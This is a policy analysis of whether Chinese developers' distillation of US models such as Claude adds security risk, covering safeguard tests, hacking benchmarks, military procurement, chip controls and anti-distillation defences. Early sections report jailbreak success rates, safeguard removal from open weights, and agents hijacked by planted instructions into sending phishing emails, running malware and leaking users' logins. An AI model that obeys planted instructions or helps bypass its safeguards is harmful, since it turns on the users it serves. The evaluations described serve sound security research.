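CAISI has published the most extensive comparisons of Chinese and US models. In September 2025, it compared three DeepSeek models with four US ones. When it used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were also 12 times more likely than those built on US frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks.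 In simulations, these agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better on some of these tests in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of the public hijacking attacks succeeded against it. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models, though less often than other Chinese models.

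Later models have shown similar weaknesses. According to UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and three colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but its result is consistent with what CAISI found for GLM-5.2.

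Chinese developers also publish little about their own safety tests. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021 and found published safety results for only 31 (China Economic Review, *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, 2026). Only nine of those models had results published at or before launch. The companies may have tested other models privately.

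All this is good evidence that Chinese models have weaker safeguards, but not that copying is the reason. Anthropic has accused Z.ai and DeepSeek of copying Claude, yet CAISI found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 more resistant to jailbreaks and hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models it tested. The effort each developer puts into safety seems to make a large difference. To separate this from the effect of copying, CAISI would have to test similar models that had not been trained on Claude's outputs.

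The tests also favour US models in one respect. CAISI ran a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai might use on its service, but tested the US models with their providers' filters switched on. This comparison is appropriate for judging what an attacker can do with a downloaded model, but it is weaker evidence of how well each developer trained its model to refuse. The US government also has an interest in the result. When CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation, the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said it showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

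### What could someone do with these models?

Weak safeguards matter only if a model can do something dangerous. Most of the public evidence concerns hacking, where Chinese models have improved quickly but still trail the best US ones. The figures below come from CAISI's evaluations of Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and from its joint test of Kimi K3 with AISI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exact scores for the joint test.

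| Chinese model | Evaluation published | Hacking test | Score | US models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Cybench | 40% | GPT-5 73.5%, Opus 4 46.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% (estimate from some of the tasks) | GPT-5.5 71%, Opus 4.6 46% |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3% | GPT-5.5 70.5%, Mythos Preview 65.6%, Opus 4.8 48.4% |
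| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | ExploitBench | 21.4% | Mythos Preview 57.2%, GPT-5.5 40.7%, Opus 4.8 38.1% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | ExploitBench | 32.2% | Leading models 76.2% on average |

ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and measures how powerful an exploit it can build from each. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take control of the target. The leading US models achieved this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and K3 for none. For the 2026 tests, CAISI used versions of the US models with their outer safeguards switched off, so their scores don't show what an ordinary customer can get from those models.

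K3 did better in a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. In one of its ten attempts, K3 completed all 32. The simulated network was built with a route for the attacker and had nobody defending it. Even so, AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone gave it initial access. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found K3 much more reliable in long hacking tasks than earlier open-weight models.

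GLM-5.3 then narrowed the gap further. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to selected users five months earlier because of this ability. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai's own results show a wider gap with the newer Mythos 5, which scored 78.0% on ExploitBench, compared with 54.4% for GLM-5.3.

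### The right comparison

To find out how much danger copying adds, one has to compare the copied model with the model its developer would otherwise have released. If Moonshot had never copied Claude, people who wanted to misuse an open-weight model could still have downloaded one from Moonshot or a competitor. Readers of Anthropic's warning might instead compare Claude, with all its protections, to a copy without them, which leaves out these other models.

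Developers can train an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests, but AISI notes that people with the weights can often reverse this easily. CAISI warns that someone who hosts GLM-5.2 can circumvent its safeguards no matter how well they resist jailbreaks. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200. Better safeguards in a copied open-weight model would therefore mostly deter casual misuse. Open-weight models from US companies, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, have the same weakness.

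What copying can change is the date on which a dangerous capability becomes available without effective safeguards. The added danger is roughly:

added danger = harm per month × months gained

Harm per month is the extra damage people would do with the open model in each month they had it early. Months gained is how much earlier copying made the capability available. If a copied model led to $100 million of extra damage a month and came out one month early, copying would add $100 million. If the figures were $2 billion and six months, it would add $12 billion. These numbers are invented, but the evidence doesn't rule out either case.

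The months gained by copying run only until a similar open model would have appeared anyway. Suppose copying lets Moonshot release a model in July instead of October, but another developer would have released an equally dangerous one in August without copying. The public gets the capability only one month early. If the other developer also relies on copying, its model would be delayed without it, and the gain could be the full three months.

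### How many months does copying gain?

AISI found in 2026 that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI describes this gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. The gap shrank by roughly two or three months, and copying could account for some, all or none of that. If the gap would otherwise have grown, copying could have shortened it by more than three months.

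Copying may help less with hacking than with ordinary programming, because US providers try to block harmful requests, as Z.ai reportedly found with Fable 5. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 trailed US models so badly at building exploits. That would make sense if Moonshot could collect many examples of Claude coding but few of it hacking.

A student model can also become better at hacking than its alleged teacher. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, compared GLM-5.1 with Claude Opus 4.6, the model critics say Z.ai distilled it from. He tested both on ten break-in scenarios based on flaws his team had found, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a major US bank. GLM-5.1 did better overall, although the newer Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 beat it. The flaws were not public, so the developers could hardly have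 trained their models on the answers.

The result can support either side. If Z.ai copied Opus 4.6, the teacher's ability did not limit how dangerous the student could become. But the rest of the student's ability must have come from elsewhere, probably Z.ai's own training, and a ban on copying wouldn't remove it. Sokhansanj wants CAISI to test whether distillation materially improves dangerous capabilities, and argues that stronger restrictions should wait for the answer.

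### How much harm would an early release do?

In October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, Lambert wrote that no serious attack had been publicly linked to the model, according to Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It is some evidence that the harm per month is not enormous, but a month is a short time for attackers to plan and carry out an attack and for investigators to trace it to a particular model. Attackers who run the model on their own computers also leave no record with a provider.

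Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that this privacy is the main danger. With GLM-5.2, attackers can run long hacking tasks without a company watching them. He expects criminals to sell access to such models, as they already sell malware and stolen passwords. The cost is unlikely to stop them. AISI estimated that one run of its simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although V4 Pro did not get as far.

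A capable model is also probably more harmful the earlier an attacker gets it, because defenders have had less time to fix flaws. Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. If copying shortens the time defenders have to fix such flaws, they lose some of the months when early access is most valuable.

For biological weapons, an average monthly figure could be misleading, because nearly every month might pass without an attack and one might bring a catastrophe. To use invented figures again, a 0.1% monthly chance of an attack that did $1 trillion of damage would average out to $1 billion a month. The real probability can't be estimated from CAISI's biology test, which measures how often and how fully a model answers, not whether its answers are correct.

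### Defenders use open models too

An earlier release helps defenders as well as attackers, so the formula needs another term:

net added danger = (harm per month − benefit to defenders per month) × months gained

Releasing a model earlier makes the public safer if the benefit is larger than the harm. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). AISI says that organisations can run these models without sending data to a provider, and that some safety research requires access to the weights. Even the Anthropic researchers who criticised GLM-5.3 accept that its abilities can help people secure their systems.

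The benefit is greatest for defenders who can't use the best closed models. Saxe complains that Anthropic kept Mythos from many of them while attackers gained GLM-5.2. *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* (Wei, 2026) cites the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face as an example of a Chinese model helping defenders. It is an opinion piece about one incident, but it shows that the benefit is more than theoretical.

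An attacker may need only one flaw, while a defender has to find the important ones, write fixes and get people to install them. A hospital with nobody to repair its outdated software might gain little from a model that finds 50 flaws in it. This suggests that a sudden release of a powerful hacking model would help attackers first, even if defenders gained more in the long run. No one has measured whether GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 helps attackers more than defenders.

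### Kimi K3.1 Pro

At least one developer accused of copying has taken steps on safety. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training before releasing its weights.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot had noticed the model's hacking ability rising steadily with more post-training. Moonshot traced the increase to security-related text in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning, so it removed both and kept the general coding tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, giving it three attempts at each.

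| Model | Flaws exploited in Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, without the removals | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The removals doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but left it far better at hacking than K3. Most of its skill evidently didn't depend on the material Moonshot removed. Much of it probably came from general coding ability. If so, a developer that copied only Claude's ordinary programming could still end up with a better hacking model, even if a filter blocked questions about hacking.

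Removing training data has an advantage over teaching a model to refuse, because switching off a model's refusals can't give it a skill it never learned. Someone with enough security data could still try to train the model in that skill. Moonshot may have acted partly under pressure. A week before the announcement, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that find software flaws.

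Moonshot says it doesn't want its open models to advance the frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. But those closed models have filters and account monitoring, which K3.1 Pro loses as soon as someone downloads it. Other open models are therefore a better comparison for judging the added danger. By Moonshot's own count, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash was already slightly better at exploiting these flaws. If that is right, K3.1 Pro gave attackers little they couldn't already download, whether or not Moonshot copied Claude to build it.

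## Does copying strengthen a rival state?

Copying probably strengthens China's armed forces and security services somewhat, because they use models from companies that US developers accuse of distillation. Public documents show a lot of military interest in these models and some use, but not how much the military has gained or how much of the gain comes from copying.

The argument has four steps:

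1. A Chinese company trains its model on a US model's outputs.
2. The model becomes better, or comes out sooner, than it otherwise would have.
3. The armed forces or security services adopt it.
4. They can then do something that they couldn't have done as soon with other tools.

The first step is well supported, and the second is likely, though the gain may be only a few months. The last two depend on what the Chinese state does with the models.

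### From company to army

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, can download an open-weight model like anyone else, so it doesn't need a company's help to use one. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick of CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, write that commercial developers, as far as they know, make China's most capable models, and that the PLA can get these through contracts or by adopting open ones. They had earlier studied how the PLA draws on civilian AI in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025).

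The state can also demand help. CNAS notes that Chinese law requires all organisations to cooperate with the security services. US officials say that DeepSeek has "willingly" supported military and intelligence operations, according to Just Security. That may be true, but the PLA could use DeepSeek's open models without the company's help. A company's willingness matters more when its model is closed or the military wants custom work.

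### What the PLA has tried to buy

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted systems to advise commanders, detect ships and submarines, recognise faces and make deepfakes. Most of the requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments and prototypes. The researchers found no requests for major weapons systems.

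The requests are evidence of intention, but Probasco and colleagues write that they can't tell which ones led to working systems. IAPS uses the study as evidence about copying when it argues that distillation is a matter for the government, but the dates are a problem. The requests end in December 2024, the month DeepSeek released V3, and US agencies date the Chinese distillation campaigns from late 2024, so very few of the requests can have been for models that those campaigns improved.

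Later requests are more relevant. In March 2025, according to McFaul and Bresnick, a military unit in Anhui Province wanted a training system for cyber operations that would work with DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack". In August, another unit wanted a DeepSeek system for translation, document writing and flight-path analysis. Other requests involved using DeepSeek for commanding groups of unmanned vehicles and for "psychological attack". McFaul and Bresnick write that the PLA is deploying such models, but accept that procurement documents don't support comprehensive claims about adoption.

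*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), an article from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, provides some evidence of actual use. Over six months, the PLA sought tools built on DeepSeek in dozens of procurement documents, and private companies won most of the contracts. A senior engineer who had worked on two Chinese fighter jets said his team was already using DeepSeek. Police forces were testing it too, mostly for drafting documents and other basic tasks.

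Cheung and Lau call this adoption "nascent". The PLA's procurement platform posts about 25,000 notices a day, or some 4.5 million in six months, and DeepSeek appeared in a tiny share of them. Some military researchers also considered R1 too large for small drones and warned that V3, which they described as more compact, sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. R1 and V3 have the same number of weights, so at least some of these researchers may have had little experience with the models.

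Reuters also reviewed hundreds of military research papers, patents and procurement records, but could not establish whether all the products they described had been built. The Decoder reported that several PLA documents mentioned DeepSeek and only one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Yet Alibaba later ran the largest campaign to copy Claude's capabilities that Anthropic has measured. The PLA evidently didn't choose models by how much their developers had copied from Claude, although DeepSeek may have copied more from other companies.

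### Military research on distillation

*Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026), a second Jamestown article, gives more direct evidence that the military itself copies models. It reviews dozens of Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026. In one, members of a PLA unit, possibly from the Rocket Force, distilled OpenAI's GPT-3.5 into smaller models that summarised computer code almost as well. In another, researchers at Xidian University worked with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police. They had an OpenAI model write eight answers to each question, corrected the weaker ones by hand and used the results to improve their own model.

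These papers describe small-scale research. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and by the time the PLA unit published its paper in 2025, anyone could download a better model. Cheung points out that Chinese journals take a year or two to publish, so current military work may be more advanced.

Some of the other examples are weaker. Cheung presents a paper from the University of Science and Technology of China as an attempt to conceal distillation. But its title refers to a backdoor attack, which plants a hidden flaw in a model, in this case one that several parties train together. The researchers apparently used distillation to hide the flaw. In another project, PLA researchers distilled several models into a stand-in they could practise attacking, so they probably wanted to fool other systems rather than build a capable model. The article's notes for three further papers also seem to be mixed up, so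 those examples are hard to check.

Most of the police and surveillance research in Cheung's review used Chinese teacher models. Engineers at a state-owned electronics group, for instance, shrank a large security model so it could run inside street cameras and identify faces in poor light. In one exception, researchers at the North University of China, which has its roots in the weapons industry, distilled Claude into a text classifier and proposed using it to monitor social media.

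Cheung argues that many of the Chinese teacher models had learned from US models. The article cites a Chinese study in which Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude and DeepSeek's V3 named OpenAI as its creator. This is suggestive, but a model can also pick up such statements from the many chatbot conversations posted online.

### The system aimed at Taiwan

CNAS says that PLA Unit 61716, which is responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan, has worked with a Chinese company on an AI system powered by DeepSeek. The company is GoLaxy, a Beijing firm that grew out of the state-owned Chinese Academy of Sciences. In *The GoLaxy Documents*, Vanderbilt University researchers Goldstein and Benson published 399 pages of GoLaxy's leaked internal files.

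The files describe a system called GoPro that follows political debates, profiles individuals, writes posts and publishes them through hundreds of fake accounts. The Taiwanese research group Doublethink Lab analysed the files and found 170 detailed profiles of Taiwanese politicians and about 23 million household registration records, according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026). One page lists Unit 61716 among GoLaxy's active clients.

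The connection to DeepSeek comes from a different source. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reported, citing GoLaxy's website, that the company's public platform had begun using DeepSeek. Most of the leaked files are undated, and most of the dated ones are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, before DeepSeek released V3 and R1. CNAS seems to have combined the two facts. The unit may well use a system that includes DeepSeek, but these reports establish only that it was a client of a company that has adopted DeepSeek.

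The New York Times could not tell from the files whether GoLaxy had used GoPro to generate and spread propaganda automatically, or how well its campaigns had worked. Goldstein and Benson, however, wrote that AI propaganda of this kind is already "operational". GoLaxy denies building a bot network or doing any work on elections.

Even if GoPro works as advertised, a better language model might not improve it much. According to GoLaxy's own files, the bottleneck is creating large numbers of convincing fake accounts before platforms detect them. The company was also doing much of its monitoring before the distillation campaigns began. Its report for one week in late 2023 covered 634,448 online items related to Taiwan's coming election.

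OpenAI has described a clearer case of use, in which an influence operation with apparent links to Chinese law enforcement ran DeepSeek and Qwen on its own computers to write content and profile its targets. The operation still employed at least hundreds of people, so the models had not removed the need for a large staff.

### Would the military have had similar tools anyway?

The PLA could have had similar tools for many of these tasks without unauthorised distillation. In June 2024, researchers from its Academy of Military Science and two civilian universities published a study adapting Llama 13B, a model from the US company Meta, for intelligence work. Meta had released the weights, so the researchers didn't need to distil Llama or open false accounts.

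There is evidence of other cases. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a report from the security company Recorded Future, concludes that the PLA and China's defence industry have very likely built intelligence tools on models from foreign developers, including Meta and OpenAI, and Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu.

Some military requests mix the two. According to McFaul and Bresnick, a PLA laboratory asked in May 2025 for 16 Nvidia H100 chips for research with "DeepSeek-70B" and Qwen-32B. DeepSeek's best-known model of that size is a version of Llama that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. If the laboratory meant that one, it wanted the chips partly to run a model Meta built.

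Chinese developers would also have produced useful models without copying from US companies. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) credits China's open approach, in which most developers publish their weights, with much of their progress despite limited computing power. By March 2026, others had built more than 100,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen. But openness spreads whatever one developer has copied, so the other Chinese models the PLA might turn to may also have benefited from Claude or GPT.

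PLA experts value DeepSeek partly because it reduces China's dependence on foreign technology, so the PLA might be reluctant to rely on an American model in real operations, even one it could download and inspect. Without copying, it would most likely use a slightly older or weaker Chinese model instead.

Whether that would matter depends on what is delaying the military. Suppose copying allows a company to release a model in January instead of April, and the PLA needs a year to adapt it. If the PLA can't begin until it has the model, it gets a working system three months earlier. But if it also needs secure hardware that won't arrive until April of the next year, copying saves it no time. The short deadlines in the PLA's requests and the doubts about testing and reliability suggest that it can move quickly on small projects but will take longer on larger ones.

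A few months could matter most in hacking, because finding new flaws in well-defended software requires a frontier model, while many translation or report-writing tasks don't. CNAS warns that more capable Chinese models would help groups like Volt Typhoon, which has positioned itself inside US critical infrastructure, and Salt Typhoon, which broke into US telecommunications companies. Both groups succeeded without today's models, but a strong model could let the same number of hackers attack more targets.

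Cheung considers military distillation a serious problem but calls the role of Western models in China's AI sector "not decisive". The phrase seems to fit the military evidence too.

### Does copying weaken chip controls?

The US restricts sales of advanced chips to China because training and running frontier models takes so many of them. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the US share of the world's high-end AI computing at about 74% and China's at about 14%.

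Copying weakens these controls because it lets a Chinese developer use computing power beyond its own chips. When Claude solves a problem for the developer, the computation runs on hardware that serves Anthropic's customers. CNAS points out that this leaves the developer's own chips free for other uses.

The developer can save far more computing than Claude uses. Suppose it wants a million worked solutions of 20,000 tokens each. A teacher model that nearly always succeeds must generate about 20 billion tokens. If the developer's own model succeeds only 1% of the time, it must generate about 2 trillion tokens to get the same number of solutions. Epoch AI estimates that R1 generated roughly that many in its main reinforcement learning run.

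Anthropic draws the opposite policy conclusion, arguing that the campaigns strengthen the case for controlling advanced chips because distillation at scale requires them. The claim about chips is doubtful if it refers only to the copying itself. A distiller needs hardly any computing power to collect answers, and fine-tuning on them can also take little. V3's post-training, for instance, took less than 0.2% of its chip-hours.

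Anthropic's argument is stronger for the rest of the process. A developer needs a strong pre-trained model before copied answers can help, and it needs more chips afterwards for reinforcement learning and serving customers. CNAS therefore argues that chip controls limit how much Chinese developers can improve their models with copied outputs and how widely they can deploy those models.

Both claims can be true. Suppose copying is worth as much to a developer as tripling its computing power, and chip controls halve the number of chips it can get.

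| | Without copying | With copying |
|---|---|---|
| Without chip controls | 100 units | 300 units |
| With chip controls | 50 units | 150 units |

With copying and controls together, the developer has the equivalent of 150 units, more than the 100 it would have had with neither, so copying more than cancels out the controls. But the controls still reduce the copier's total by 150 units, compared with 50 for a developer that doesn't copy. In practice, copied answers can't substitute for chips this neatly at every stage of training, and US developers get some of the same benefit by distilling their own models.

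If a Chinese developer lost access to US models but kept improving just as fast with the same chips, that would be evidence that copying does little to weaken the controls. A developer that came close to the frontier by copying, with very few advanced chips, would be evidence against Anthropic's claim.

DeepSeek looked like such a developer in January 2025, but training V3 still took millions of chip-hours. According to Just Security, a senior US official said in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, Nvidia's fastest. If so, a company accused of extensive copying still took considerable risks to get better hardware, which fits Anthropic's argument.

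Chip controls may also encourage copying, because a developer that can't buy enough chips to generate its own training data has more to gain from Claude's answers. Just Security describes distillation as the latest workaround, after stockpiling, smuggling and using data centres abroad. Tighter controls could lead to more false accounts, even if they slow Chinese progress overall.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

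Until November 2026, the controls had a large gap. A Chinese company needed a licence to buy the most advanced US chips, but it could rent them in a data centre in another country. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Commerce Department had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export.

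The department narrowed the gap on 16 November with a Bureau of Industry and Security rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to a company based in China or certain other countries. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based there. The bureau will decide on applications case by case. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence or face restrictions on future chip exports.

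Another part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the bureau thinks buyers there are more likely to pass them on.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it works with. For a chip as fast as Nvidia's H100, the calculation is:

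989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units per chip  
12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

A developer renting 760 of these chips would need about five months to repeat all of V3's training, but less than seven hours to repeat its post-training. Developers now use much more computing power for post-training than DeepSeek did then, but the limit should still do far more to stop a Chinese company from building a large model abroad than to stop it from fine-tuning one on copied answers.

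The rule targets rented chips, so its effect on distillation is mostly indirect. A company can still collect answers from Claude through a reseller, but it may have less computing power to use them. The rule also applies to Chinese companies that have never copied anyone. The bureau justifies it on the grounds that advanced models could help a foreign military or intelligence service develop weapons, conduct cyber-espionage and spread disinformation. That reasoning does not depend on whether distillation matters much.

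### China's position, and the charge of protectionism

The clearest account of the Chinese government's position still comes from a US official, who said Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique at the July meeting in Chengdu. China's Cyberspace Administration did not respond when Reuters asked for comment.

At least one Chinese academic wants to go further. Cheung writes that Han Shuo of Xiangtan University has proposed a compulsory licence that would let Chinese developers distil foreign models for a set fee, even if the owners object. Han justifies this as resistance to "malicious monopolies".

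A related objection to the US position is that "national security" can be a pretext for protecting American companies from cheaper competitors. One test is how the US government behaves when the PLA benefits from American technology and no US company loses money.

In 2024, PLA researchers wrote openly about adapting Llama, yet American companies still publish the weights of their models. In January 2026, the US government made it easier to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to commercial buyers in China, although PLA units have asked for Nvidia chips by name. The Institute for the Study of War (2026) notes that Nvidia's best chip is significantly more powerful than the H200, so the government has kept some limits. Still, if military use were the government's only concern, it would have as much reason to worry about H200 sales as about distillation.

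A reasonable explanation for the difference is that open models and chip sales bring Americans benefits that the government can weigh against the risk, whereas false accounts and stolen credentials bring very few. But this means that commercial interests partly determine which risks the government tolerates.

The November rule provides some evidence against the charge of protectionism. It exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products, because the bureau doesn't consider them a comparable threat. The rule may also reduce US chipmakers' sales. On the other hand, US companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt from the new licence requirement in the five named countries.

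Mixed motives don't make the military evidence false, because the PLA requested DeepSeek in its own procurement documents and had no interest in helping OpenAI or Anthropic. The motives are a better reason for caution about the claim that a large share of DeepSeek's value to the PLA came from copying, because most of the people who make it work for the US government or for DeepSeek's competitors.

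## Which restrictions do the arguments support, and what do they cost?

The commercial and national-security arguments both support action against developers that use false accounts to collect a model's answers. They give less support to harsher measures, such as blocking sanctions or a ban on Chinese models, which would hurt many people who have copied nothing and might not stop the copying. The companies' own technical defences have worked best so far. The US government has mainly published warnings, and the main bill against distillation had not become law by mid-November 2026.

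### Regional bans and proxy resellers

Anthropic's refusal to sell Claude in China makes sense mainly on security grounds, because a company that cared only about sales would welcome Chinese law firms and online shops as customers. The refusal has not kept out the public or the developers who distill Claude. Proxy resellers get access in the name of someone the provider accepts and sell it to people it doesn't, so the provider sees the reseller's account, not the customer.

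The resale trade is large and fairly open. CNAS found resellers on the Chinese shopping platforms Taobao and Xianyu, where the top seller of Claude access had completed over 50,000 transactions. Another reseller, CloseAI, claims that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent are clients and lists the cost of bans among its ordinary operating expenses.

Closing accounts therefore raises resellers' costs. Suppose an account costs $20 to replace and brings in $200 before the provider closes it. The reseller then spends 10% of its revenue on replacing accounts. If the provider finds accounts five times faster, each brings in only $40, and replacements take up half the revenue. The reseller has to raise its prices or give up, and distillers would notice the higher price because they buy in bulk.

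Providers can also sue. In December 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom, which suggests that such businesses are hard to close through US courts.

Much of the harm from the regional ban falls on the students and hobbyists who buy from resellers. They have no legitimate way to use Claude, and some resellers save their conversations and sell them. CNAS adds that some of this traffic runs over the networks of Chinese state-linked telecom carriers. The ban may even help distillers, because they are harder to detect among all these ordinary customers.

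### Identity checks and detection

Identity checks make false accounts harder to set up. A provider can ask a business for proof that it exists and check it against the payment details and the location of its requests. This does little against API keys stolen from legitimate companies, because those companies have already passed the checks. Honest customers lose some privacy, and the paperwork burdens a two-person start-up more than a bank.

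Once an account is open, the provider has to judge it by its traffic. CNAS divides the evidence into the content of a request, its sender, its origin and the account's behaviour over time. Resellers can disguise most of this, but the prompt still has to reach the model, so a provider can recognise a suspicious request without knowing which campaign it belongs to.

Each provider also sees only part of the traffic. Customers can use Claude through Anthropic or through Amazon's cloud service, and Amazon promises not to share the requests it receives with the model's developer. Routing services such as OpenRouter add another intermediary by connecting one application to many companies' models. If a campaign splits 900,000 requests equally among three companies, each sees 300,000 and can't tell that they are part of a larger campaign. The cloud companies also have less reason to look for such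 campaigns, since they earn money from selling many developers' models, including those of DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot.

Detection also flags honest users. In a hypothetical example, a provider has a million accounts, 25,000 of them fraudulent. Its detector catches 95% of the fraudulent accounts but also wrongly flags a small share of the 975,000 honest ones.

| Share of honest accounts wrongly flagged | Fraudulent accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Honest share of all flagged accounts |
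|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 23,750 | 19,500 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 23,750 | 975 | 4% |

If a detector correctly clears 98% of honest customers, nearly half the accounts it flags would still belong to honest customers. Researchers would be especially likely to be among them. An academic who tests a model on 50,000 exam questions sends many similar requests in a short time, much as a distiller does. A safety researcher who tries to get around a model's refusals looks even more suspicious. Providers could reduce this harm by approving such researchers in advance, but this would give the companies a say in who studies their products.

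### Hidden reasoning and altered answers

Hiding the reasoning trace protects what distillers most want. For some time it worked poorly because DeepSeek and Moonshot found ways to recover Claude's traces. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes changes Anthropic made in response in October 2026. One limits customers' ability to alter the earlier part of a conversation, and another isolates Anthropic's models from each other more strictly.

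The best evidence so far for any restriction is Anthropic's early estimate that its new defences cut the data harvested from Claude by 90% or more. However, the estimate is the company's own, and distillers have adapted before. It also measures how much data they collect, which may fall much faster than the quality of their models.

These restrictions inconvenience customers and make the model harder for them to trust. Some applications edit a conversation's history for good reasons, such as shortening it to save money, and developers may have to rewrite those applications. A hospital or bank that sees only a summary of the model's reasoning also has less information for working out why the model gave a bad answer.

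The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend a more aggressive defence, in which a provider subtly alters its answers to suspected distillers to make them less useful as training data. This could work even if the distiller notices, because a developer that knows an unknown share of its data is spoiled has to check all of it, which is part of the work it hoped to avoid. But the agencies also report that Chinese companies already test the quality of the answers they receive to detect such measures.

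The danger is to customers the provider wrongly suspects. Unlike customers who lose their accounts, those who quietly receive worse code don't know to appeal and may build it into a product. At the 45% in the table this would be indefensible, and even 4% is a lot if the customer writes medical software. A provider could reduce the risk by removing explanations that are useful mainly for training while keeping the answer correct.

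### Sharing information between competitors

If no provider can see a whole campaign, the obvious remedy is for providers to share information. CNAS suggests copying an arrangement that technology companies use against terrorist content. Each company turns a suspicious item into a hash, a short string of characters that identifies it, and the others check for matches, so nobody has to reveal a customer's text. This is harder to do for distillation than for a known video, because distillers vary their wording and an ordinary hash changes completely when one word changes. The companies would need hashes that stay similar when the prompts are similar.

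The Frontier Model Forum already enables some sharing, but xAI was not a member when CNAS wrote in June. Antitrust law also discourages members from sharing, because competitors that coordinate might fix prices or agree to shut someone out. Courts would probably judge an exchange of security information under the "rule of reason", which weighs its benefits against its harm to competition. Just Security expects narrow sharing to pass that test, but notes that cautious company lawyers will want to examine each case, which is too slow against a campaign that can change direction in a day.

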